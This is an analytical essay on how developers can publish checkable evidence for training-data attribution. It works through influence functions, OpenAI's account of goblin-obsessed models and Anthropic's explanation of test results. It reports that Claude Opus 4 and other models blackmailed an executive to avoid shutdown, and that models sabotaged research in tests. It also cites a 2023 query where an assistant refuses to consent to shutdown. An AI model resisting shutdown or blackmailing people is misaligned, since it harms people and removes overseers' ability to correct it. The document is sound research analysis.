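# Publishing evidence for training-data attribution without releasing the training corpus

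## What a training-data attribution claim says and how it can be checked

Training-data attribution tries to trace a machine-learning model's behavior to the data it learned from. Researchers use it to debug models, choose data for new ones and work out whose writing contributed to an output. Developers of large language models also rely on it when they publicly state that particular training data caused a model's behavior. Outsiders usually cannot test such a statement against the data because the developer keeps it private, so how much they can verify depends on what the developer publishes instead.

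### Pretraining and the corpus

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters batch by batch to make the actual next token more probable. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, use much smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant. The training corpus is all the text or other data the developer trained the model on.

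Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few large models whose training corpus anyone can download. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, followed by two shorter phases on selected material. Many other developers release the trained parameters but not the corpus, or release neither.

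### From a claim to a score

An attribution claim is a statement that particular training data caused, or contributed to, a particular output or behaviour. This is a stronger claim than that a document agrees with the output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates "contributive" attribution, which concerns how data shaped the model, from "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support an answer. An encyclopaedia entry may confirm that George Washington was the first American president even if the model would have given the same answer without processing that entry.

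Researchers make a contributive claim precise by choosing a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion whose origins they want to trace. They then give each training document an influence score, which estimates how much adding or removing that document would change the model's probability of giving the completion. The highest-scoring documents are called the retrieved documents, and developers usually present these as evidence.

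The best-known way to compute such scores is the influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The derivation is short. Let the loss on a document be the negative log-probability that the model gives to its text, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ at which the average loss over the corpus is lowest. At that point the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one document z a little extra weight. The lowest point moves, and differentiating the zero-gradient condition shows that it moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by the gradient of the quantity of interest, f, gives the score:

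influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Its gradient, ∇f, is the query gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how fast f rises as that parameter increases. The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ), shows how the loss on document z responds to each parameter. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The two gradients are multiplied through the inverse of the Hessian, H, which is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. One more document can shift the parameters a long way where this loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because there the rest of the corpus holds them in place. With a single parameter, a query gradient of 2, a document gradient of −1 and a curvature of 4 give a score of 0.5. If the curvature were 40,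 the score would be 0.05.

On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding one copy of the document to the corpus would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. This multiplies the completion's probability by e, or about 2.7, so a probability of 2 per cent would rise to about 5.4 per cent. Scores that large are rare. Among the eight queries whose score distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no document reached 1 and few passed 0.1, a score that would multiply the probability by about 1.1. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from the combined contributions of many documents. A claim that names three documents as the cause of a behaviour therefore deserves some suspicion.

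Anyone publishing a score should also state its scale, because scales vary between studies. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) rescale every gradient to unit length, so the score becomes a measure of similarity that can never exceed 1. A score on that scale can no longer be read in terms of e.

### Why exact checking means retraining

The formula estimates the result of an experiment. As Ruis, Mozes and colleagues explain in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), measuring a document's exact influence requires removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two results. For a large model, nobody can do this document by document. Pretraining alone took about 1.05 million GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues put the elapsed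 time for all the pretraining phases at about 47 days and the price of the whole project, including later stages, at $2.75 million.

Retraining once would not be enough to check the claim either. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. This randomness can easily hide the effect of a single document. To measure the effect of removing individual examples, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) repeated its 50 removals over 50 random seeds, even though it used a small model and a task of only 1,024 examples.

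Influence functions avoid retraining, but they still require the corpus because each score depends on the gradient of one document. Computing that gradient takes the same forward and backward pass as training on the document. Scoring every document for one query therefore costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars in 2023. To reduce the cost, they shared one pass among many queries and searched only part of the corpus, and they acknowledged that they had probably missed documents more influential than the ones they showed. Ruis and colleagues likewise scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. A sample of that size would be about 1/2,200 of the tokens in the main Olmo 3 pretraining run.

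Document gradients can be stored for later queries, but each one must still be computed once, and storing them uncompressed takes a lot of space. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes. At that size, 5 million gradients would fill 80 petabytes. Heo and colleagues compress each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, which loses some accuracy. Li and colleagues answer repeated queries about a 70-billion-parameter model from a compressed store covering 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but they leave the test at pretraining scale to future work.

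Publishing a corpus would not by itself make attribution claims easy to check. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 data, but confirming that no other document outranks a published top ten would take computation on the scale of the original training run. Confirming the score of one named document takes far less. It requires one document gradient, one query gradient and an approximation of the Hessian, which a developer fits once per model; Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 documents to fit theirs. To do this, an outsider needs access to the model, the exact text and the fitted approximation.

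### Four checks

An attribution claim can fail in several independent ways, and each needs its own test. A membership check tests whether a document shown as evidence was in the training corpus. A computation check tests whether the reported scores follow from the stated method, model and data. A completeness check tests whether the developer left out documents, queries or results that would weaken the claim. A causal check tests whether changing the training data changes the behaviour as the claim predicts.

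A toy example with invented numbers shows how they differ. A model is trained on a corpus of ten documents and answers "Please don't" when a user says the model is about to be switched off. The developer claims that the model learned this from science fiction and publishes three of the ten documents with their scores.

| Document | Influence score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Sample dialogues, written for the developer, in which an assistant objects to shutdown | 0.42 | No |
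| B. Short story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew | 0.30 | Yes |
| C. Review of a film about a robot | 0.21 | Yes |
| D. Forum thread whose members play the part of an AI | 0.18 | No |
| E. Chapter of a novel with an android's last words | 0.15 | Yes |
| F. Memoir of a hospice nurse | 0.09 | No |
| G. News report on a factory closure | 0.04 | No |
| H. Server maintenance manual | 0.01 | No |
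| I. Soup recipe | 0.00 | No |
| J. Essay arguing that machines should accept being switched off | −0.20 | No |

Suppose the developer cut long texts at a fixed length, so the copy of story B in the corpus ends before the computer begins to plead, but the published version includes the whole scene. Readers would then be persuaded by a passage that played no part in training. A membership check would catch the difference if it compared the exact text and not just the title.

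Or suppose that a software error inflated the score of the film review, C, whose true score is 0.02. The document and query are both genuine, so only a computation check, which reruns the stated method, would reveal the mistake. This check requires a full description of the method, because small choices can greatly change a ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts so that they knew which documents were the real source of its answers. With the usual loss function, one of those documents ranked 582nd out of 1,000. It ranked first when they used a similar loss function that does not shrink the gradient on tokens the model already predicts with confidence. If a developer reports only that the scores come from "influence functions", nobody else can reproduce them.

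The most damaging omission in the toy case is document A, which has the highest score and suggests that the behaviour came from material the developer commissioned. The three published documents account for 0.66 of the total positive influence of 1.40, slightly less than half, and essay J has a negative influence. The selection can mislead even if every published document is authentic and every published score is correct, so it takes the completeness check to detect the omission.

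The same goes for a convenient choice of query. Perhaps the developer tried six ways of announcing the shutdown, found that the sample dialogues dominated for five of them, and published only the sixth, where fiction came out on top. Someone who scored all ten documents for the published query would find nothing wrong. This is also a failure of completeness, because the other five queries are missing. It is harder to detect, because even someone with the entire corpus could not tell which queries the developer had tried and dropped.

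Even if the developer is scrupulous on all these points, the scores only predict the effect of removing documents. If the effects of documents B, C and E add up, removing all three should lower the log-probability of "Please don't" by 0.66, which would cut its probability from, say, 10 per cent to 5.2 per cent. If the retrained model still gives the answer 9.8 per cent of the time, because the dialogues and the forum thread teach it the same thing, the claim has failed its causal check, although it passed the other three.

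### How often forecasts and retraining agree

Causal checks have given mixed results. In *Bergson*, an open-source library of attribution code, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times to see how well different methods predicted the outcome. EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation used in both the Anthropic and the Cohere studies, reached a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A method called MAGIC, which works backwards through the entire training run, reached 0.98, but it needs the run's intermediate states, which outsiders seldom have. Different methods also give conflicting results about which documents matter. The experiment shows that a correctly computed score can be a poor prediction, though its figures come from small-scale fine-tuning and may not carry over to the pretraining of a large model.

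Results for groups of documents are better in some experiments. Ruis and colleagues removed documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data in order of influence, and the model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But Matlin and colleagues report that when Coalson and colleagues dropped the top-ranked tenth of documents in an experiment on toxic language, toxicity fell by at most 10 per cent. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a group's effect may not equal the sum of its members' scores, and that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions. Evidence about one does not establish the effect of another, so a causal check has to change the data in the way the claim describes.

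Reading the retrieved documents is no substitute for this, because a document that looks like the obvious source of an answer can be dispensable, and one that looks irrelevant can score high. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given grammatical pattern or fact, which told them where the knowledge had come from, and then examined which sentences received high influence scores. Even with public data and models of this size, they scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, because scoring everything would have taken too much computation. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but often indirectly. For factual queries to their Wikipedia-trained model, 66 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects (Paris without France, for instance), and 19 per cent mentioned both.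 Deleting the sentences that supported the facts and retraining lowered that model's accuracy on them by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent.

### What a developer can publish instead

Developers withhold their corpora for three main reasons. The text includes copyrighted works that they may have no right to redistribute, and publishing a list of those works could invite lawsuits. It contains personal information about people who never agreed to its publication. And the choice and mixture of data is a trade secret, one of the things that make a model better than its competitors. Attribution results carry a further risk of their own: Matlin and colleagues note that a map from data to abilities could help an attacker to plant harmful training data. None of this prevents a developer from publishing something less than the corpus:

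- The text of the retrieved documents, in full or in extract, puts the evidence itself in front of readers.
- A document identifier points to a document without reproducing it, for example by a web address with a crawl date or a record number in a public dataset.
- A content hash is a short fixed-length string computed from a document, which changes if the document changes and does not contain its text.
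- A commitment is a published value that binds the developer to data kept secret, so that others can detect later changes to the data.
- The full score distribution gives the scores of every document searched for a query, and not only those of the top few.
- A preregistration sets out the queries, method and analysis, with a timestamp, before the developer knows the results.
- The code, together with its settings, specifies how the developer turned a model and a set of documents into scores.
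- A cryptographic proof lets others confirm that a stated computation ran on the committed data without seeing the data.

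## Two 2026 explanations of model behaviour published without training documents

In April and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published explanations of why their models had behaved strangely. Both traced the behaviour to training, but neither published a document, identifier, hash or influence score for the material it held responsible. OpenAI supported its explanation with a handful of summary statistics, and Anthropic used a series of training experiments.

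### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless habit. Successive GPT models, which run the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Many people learned of the habit through an attempt to suppress it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that users had found standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex that forbade talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

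OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led staff to count verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These figures do not show how common either word was. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time.

Mentions of goblins increased again after GPT-5.4, and staff found that they clustered in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which worked through a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts) asking for a playful, unpretentious mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread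 more evenly. But a prompt that asks for whimsy will produce some whimsy whatever the training, so the clustering was not enough by itself to identify a training cause.

OpenAI examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. It used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with the creature words.

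The 76.2 per cent figure is the most important number in the account and the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the audited datasets, any sample answers or the reward scores. It could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 762 out of 1,000. If the reward neither favoured nor penalised goblins, and each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance about once in 75 tries, whereas 762 or more out of 1,000 would practically never occur. The figure also doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins, since either a tiny or a huge advantage could produce it.

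The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It inferred that the habit had transferred to answers given without the prompt, and proposed a feedback loop in which rewarding answers that mention goblins makes the model produce more of them. Some of these answers then enter the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found "many datapoints" with the two words, and suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

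Transfer would make the two curves rise together, but so would a common cause. If goblin-filled examples had entered the fine-tuning data from some other source, they could have raised the rate in both settings at once.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily such a habit spreads in two open models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one fixed system prompt for each training run, and then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. When they trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a mention rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. But when the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, further training under a particular prompt also raised the average rate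 under other prompts, from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent.

The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues trained with examples rather than rewards, and their models are much smaller than GPT-5.5. Still, it suggests that rewarding mentions of goblins under one prompt may not be enough to spread them everywhere, and that reusing goblin-filled answers in fine-tuning may have caused much of the spread. OpenAI gave no exact figure for that step, only "many".

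Questioning the finished models would not have established the cause. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, describes about an hour of such tests. Five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. The writer took this as evidence that the behaviour was not an artefact of reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI concluded roughly the opposite. None of the tests used the Nerdy prompt, and an outsider had no way to know that it mattered.

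### Anthropic's blackmail result

Anthropic's case is more serious. In one of its safety tests, an AI with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs. Other companies' models did so too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives rates of 96 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A cause common to several developers' models therefore seems likely. Text from the internet is one possible cause, and another is the contrived test that all the models faced.

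Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three hypotheses: Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other abilities had generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps, so that Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining in unfamiliar situations. They now consider the gaps "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the AI acts on its own with software tools. On this account, the model treats the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually continue.

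Some fairly direct evidence comes from a related test that gives the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character and left other AI characters as pretraining had made them. But the rate was still high under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the behaviour.

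The case against the rival hypotheses is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, found that misalignment fell during the run, and concluded that their training had not been encouraging it. But they used a subset of training tasks that target harmlessness. The run can show that those tasks did no damage, but it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other abilities did, as the second hypothesis proposes. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for general readers, reduces the three hypotheses to two and describes a similar run, in which the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off.

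Most of the work consisted of interventions: add some training material, then repeat the tests. To change the model's expectations about AI, Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, which has been through pretraining only, and trained it on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories. The AI in these stories acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and the plots were not written around blackmail. After the same generic chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had skipped the stories. The other interventions had these effects:

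| Added training material | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens in which an AI declines temptations much like those in the tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | 22% | 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 22% | about 1% |
| A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories | 65% | 19% |

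The 22 per cent is an average over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4. The 65 per cent is an experimental model's blackmail rate alone, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others.

### From "most likely" to "traced"

None of these experiments examined the pretraining corpus, so Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AIs through science fiction. In their account, those expectations mattered because safety training had left a gap. Anthropic's social-media post, as quoted by Euronews (2026), makes a broader claim, that "the original source of the behaviour" was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The post qualifies this with "We believe", but it attributes the behaviour itself to internet text, while Kutasov and colleagues attribute only some of the model's expectations to science fiction.

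Press reports went further. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "primarily the result of" such text. The Next Web wrote that the company "has traced" it to science fiction, but later in the article conceded that it is hard to say whether the explanation is complete. Anthropic's version for general readers attributes the behaviour to the pre-trained model and does not mention science fiction as a source. All five texts rested on the same experiments, but readers could have come away with quite different attribution claims depending on which one they read.

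### Why a remedy does not identify a cause

The story experiments show that a certain kind of text can reduce blackmail. Simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't imply that the opposite kind of text caused the blackmail.

The blackmail rates can be converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which separate influences can be added up. The rate fell from 65 per cent (0.62) to 19 per cent (−1.45), so the added documents lowered the log-odds of blackmail by about 2.07. Consider two hypothetical models that both start at 0.62. In model A, menacing fiction contributes 1.5 of log-odds, and the wording of the test and other training supply the rest. In model B, fiction contributes nothing. The same documents could lower the log-odds by 2.07 in both models, and an experimenter would see the rate fall from 65 to 19 per cent in either case. To tell the models apart, the experimenter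 would have to remove the fiction and retrain, which would reduce model A's rate to about 29 per cent and leave model B's at 65.

Anthropic's other results also show, without invented numbers, that an effective remedy need not reveal what caused the behaviour. Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, even though the advice conversations are not stories and the AI in them is in no danger. A shortage of such conversations is not a plausible explanation for why Claude blackmailed people. The success of such different remedies does support the broader diagnosis that safety training had not covered this kind of situation.

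The story result also does not show which feature of the stories mattered, because the baseline model had no document training. The effect could have come from the well-behaved AI characters or from extra fiction in general. A third model, trained on 14 million tokens of stories with no AI in them, would have helped distinguish the two. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly what such stories need to contain.

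### Changing the pretraining data itself

The missing experiment is to vary what a model's pretraining data contains about AI while holding everything else fixed. Before Anthropic published, TurnTrout (2025) had proposed in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that text about misbehaving AIs could make models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

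Tice and colleagues trained four models, the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. For the third and fourth, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents describe AIs in high-stakes situations, which choose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise.

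| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the rates after all four models had received the same fine-tuning, with a system prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

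The filtered model comes closest to a causal check on Anthropic's explanation, because the researchers removed the suspect text and misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. However, a model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one about 50 per cent of the time, which is close to the unfiltered model's 45 per cent. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, which moves the score towards 50 per cent when researchers average over both orders, as Tice and colleagues did. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect indecision rather than a leaning towards misconduct.

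Adding text about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six points on the covered questions and not at all on the others. After fine-tuning, the model trained on this text made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues confined the misaligned-AI documents to the final 1 per cent of base training, the rate reached 74 per cent, and it was still 43 per cent after fine-tuning. They did only one training run per condition, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the smaller effects.

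The results in *Alignment Pretraining* support the idea that models fall back on pretraining. According to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, further fine-tuning on harmless data partly undid the effects of post-training and moved the models back towards their earlier rates. The results are much less useful for judging the effect of science fiction, because the blocklist removed news and research about AI along with the novels, and the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction passages.

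When Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, they added 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories had far less effect than documents that describe how AIs behave in situations like those in the test. Anthropic got a significant effect from 14 million tokens of stories. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the stories, since Anthropic asked for stories about superintelligent AI that embodies its constitution. The open experiments make it credible that text about AI shaped Claude's behaviour, but they leave the role of fiction unsettled.

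### The four checks, and what a little more would have added

No outsider can run a membership check on either explanation, because neither company published a document it considered responsible for the behaviour. Claude's corpus almost certainly contains stories about rebellious machines. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of an ordinary web corpus, though much of that was general discussion of AI. But knowing that a corpus contains such stories is much weaker evidence than knowing that it contains particular texts that affected the model. Anthropic could have published some of those texts, as it did in its 2023 influence study. OpenAI could have published a few dozen of the goblin examples from its fine-tuning data. If its feedback-loop explanation is right, models wrote many of these answers, so they should raise fewer copyright problems than books or articles would, though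 OpenAI would have to remove personal information from users' messages. It could even more easily have reported how many fine-tuning examples mention goblins, what share of the total they make up, and how many came from the Nerdy setting.

The two explanations do slightly better on the computation check. Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate its percentages, because they come from private logs. A table with one row per audited dataset, giving the number of answers and the average difference in reward, would have shown whether the preference was large or trivial without exposing any text. Anthropic released code with its original blackmail study, so others can run the same scenario on a publicly available model, but they cannot test the experimental models behind the 65 and 19 per cent figures. Kutasov and colleagues printed the prompt that generated their stories, so another laboratory can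 attempt something similar on an open model. If they had also released the stories, about a hundred novels' worth of synthetic text, that laboratory could have used the same material.

Anthropic's account is more complete than OpenAI's. Kutasov and colleagues report interventions that barely worked, including one that reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent, and they list limitations at length. They do not include a survey of the corpus. If stories in which an AI accepts being switched off were as common there as stories in which it resists, the explanation would need revising. OpenAI did not describe the other rewards in its audit, or the datasets that make up the remaining 23.8 per cent. It also gave no results for a comparison word. If the Nerdy reward had favoured "wizard" and "dragon" just as strongly, readers would want to know why the models became fixated on goblins in particular.

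OpenAI could run a causal check but had not yet reported one. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking declined after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this removed a prompt and did not change the model's training. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with the feedback loop. OpenAI has since dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, too late to affect GPT-5.5. The rate of goblin mentions in the first model trained after these changes would test the explanation. Also training a small model with only the reward removed would make the test stronger, because filtering goblins out of the data should reduce mentions whatever their origin.

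Anthropic could run an equivalent experiment by removing fiction about hostile AI from a corpus and retraining. Its production models are not a substitute for that experiment because Anthropic changed many parts of their training at once. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Anthropic has since found other concerning behaviour in new simulated settings. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so a large developer could easily afford to train a pair of small models that differed only in whether their training data included science fiction about AI, and could publish the result without releasing the corpus. The result would show whether fiction can have the effect that Anthropic attributes to it, though it would not prove where Claude's behaviour came from.

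## Anthropic's 2023 influence study: printing the text of retrieved passages

In a 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic examined an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down and printed the passages that appeared to make the refusal more likely. Three years later, Anthropic explained the blackmail result without showing any training documents. The 2023 study extended influence functions to large language models. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

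### How the researchers searched the corpus

Grosse and colleagues used four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They counted influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence.

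The researchers scored sequences of 512 tokens, or about a page of text, so many of the "documents" in the study are fragments of longer works. They chose the sequences in two ways. The first was a word-overlap search called TF-IDF, which ranks sequences by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Scoring only the top 10,000 sequences from this search takes little compute, but it misses passages that express a similar idea in different words, which the researchers most wanted to find.

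The second way was to score a large unfiltered sample. The researchers estimated from an initial scan that, for most queries, a sample of about 5 million sequences would contain ten as influential as the top ten from the word-overlap search. They then scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5.1 billion tokens.

The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant that was larger than any of the four models. The researchers took the assistant's words and calculated which training sequences would make a smaller, pretrained model more likely to produce them. They therefore claim only to explain how the response came to be in the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that response over others.

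### What they published

The paper has five kinds of evidence:

- the full prompts and completions of 29 queries
- the text of high-scoring passages, including ten each from the smallest and largest models for the shutdown query
- heatmaps that colour each token of a passage by its contribution to the score
- graphs of the highest scores for eight queries, with a fitted curve for each
- 126 short summaries by paid crowdworkers, covering the six top passages for seven queries at three model sizes, each with its score

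The paper gives no web address, crawl date, title or source dataset for any retrieved passage, and it does not link to code or a file of scores. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), does not mention releasing any of this either. Since Anthropic also kept the models private, outsiders could not recalculate any of the scores.

The fitted curves are power laws, in which passages become rarer by a constant factor each time the score doubles. The fitted exponent for the shutdown query is 2.28, but readers cannot be sure what it means. By the paper's formula, passages above twice a given score should be about a fifth as common as passages above that score (2^−2.28 ≈ 0.21). But Grosse and colleagues also write that this exponent implies an infinite standard deviation, which is true only under another convention, where the proportion would be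 about two-fifths (2^−1.28 ≈ 0.41). They fitted each curve to the top 500 scores from a scan of more than 5 million sequences. Publishing those 500 scores would have let readers fit the curve themselves without exposing any text.

### The shutdown query

In the shutdown query, a user tells an AI that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The AI refuses and says it enjoys living and would prefer to keep existing and learning.

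The ten passages printed for the 810-million-parameter model cover subjects including Anglican clergy after the American Revolution, a coalition crisis in Israel, stock-market analysis and arsenic in Bangladeshi wells. They share phrases such as "continue existing" or "as long as" with the refusal, but Anthropic called the most influential ones "otherwise irrelevant". Readers can confirm this from the printed text.

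The passages for the 52-billion-parameter model are quite different. In the order in which they appear in the paper, they are:

| Passage | Apparent link to the refusal |
|---|---|
| The ship's computer Hal talks to the crew before the engines fire | An AI that seems lonely and asks why the crew must leave |
| A man dying of thirst in the desert meets a snake | Survival |
| Geometric shapes discuss beings who live on a line | None obvious |
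| A critic attacks a US intelligence assessment of jihadism | The phrase "on the continuation of" |
| A list of stock replies for a chatbot | An AI answers questions about its feelings |
| Aliens inside a human's head discuss whether to spare humanity | Survival, and the phrase "continue existing" |
| A household AI will not let its owner out to buy a takeaway | An AI that disobeys |
| A dealer tries to recover the price of a truck | None obvious |
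| Forum users question a visiting machine intelligence | A machine that cares about its "continued function" |
| A writer argues that the state cannot compel anyone to donate bone marrow or carry a pregnancy | Refusal of consent, and the phrase "do not consent" |

The contrast between the two lists supports the main finding that larger models draw on passages with a more abstract connection to the query. But the researchers' description of the second list seems somewhat generous. Grosse and colleagues write that the larger model's passages "largely consist of science fiction" in which an AI behaves in a humanlike way. Only three of the ten clearly fit: the scene with Hal, the household AI and the machine intelligence. The chatbot's replies concern an AI's emotions but mostly deny that it has any. The researchers also say that the passages share little wording with the query, yet three contain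 exact phrases from the refusal. They may have based their description on a longer list than the ten they printed. Readers could not have checked the description against the passages if the researchers had published only the description.

Readers can't tell from the passages alone whether shared phrases or shared themes produced the high scores, but a translation experiment in the study provides better evidence. The researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and rescored each model's top ten English passages. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated refusals. The influence across languages grew with model size and was considerable in the 52-billion-parameter model. A Korean sentence shares no phrases with an English passage, so the larger model must have relied at least partly on something more abstract.

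### What readers cannot tell from the text

The printed text is weak evidence that Anthropic trained a model on these passages, since anyone could copy a page of a novel into a paper. Readers may well believe it because Anthropic had little reason to invent such an odd list, but they are still relying on trust.

The evidence that the method works is limited. The researchers tested it with six queries made from famous quotations, including the Gettysburg Address, and the top results always contained the quotation. They printed two of these results, so readers can see that the method finds exact copies when the corpus contains them. Readers can learn little from this test about the shutdown passages, which are not copies of the refusal and are printed without scores.

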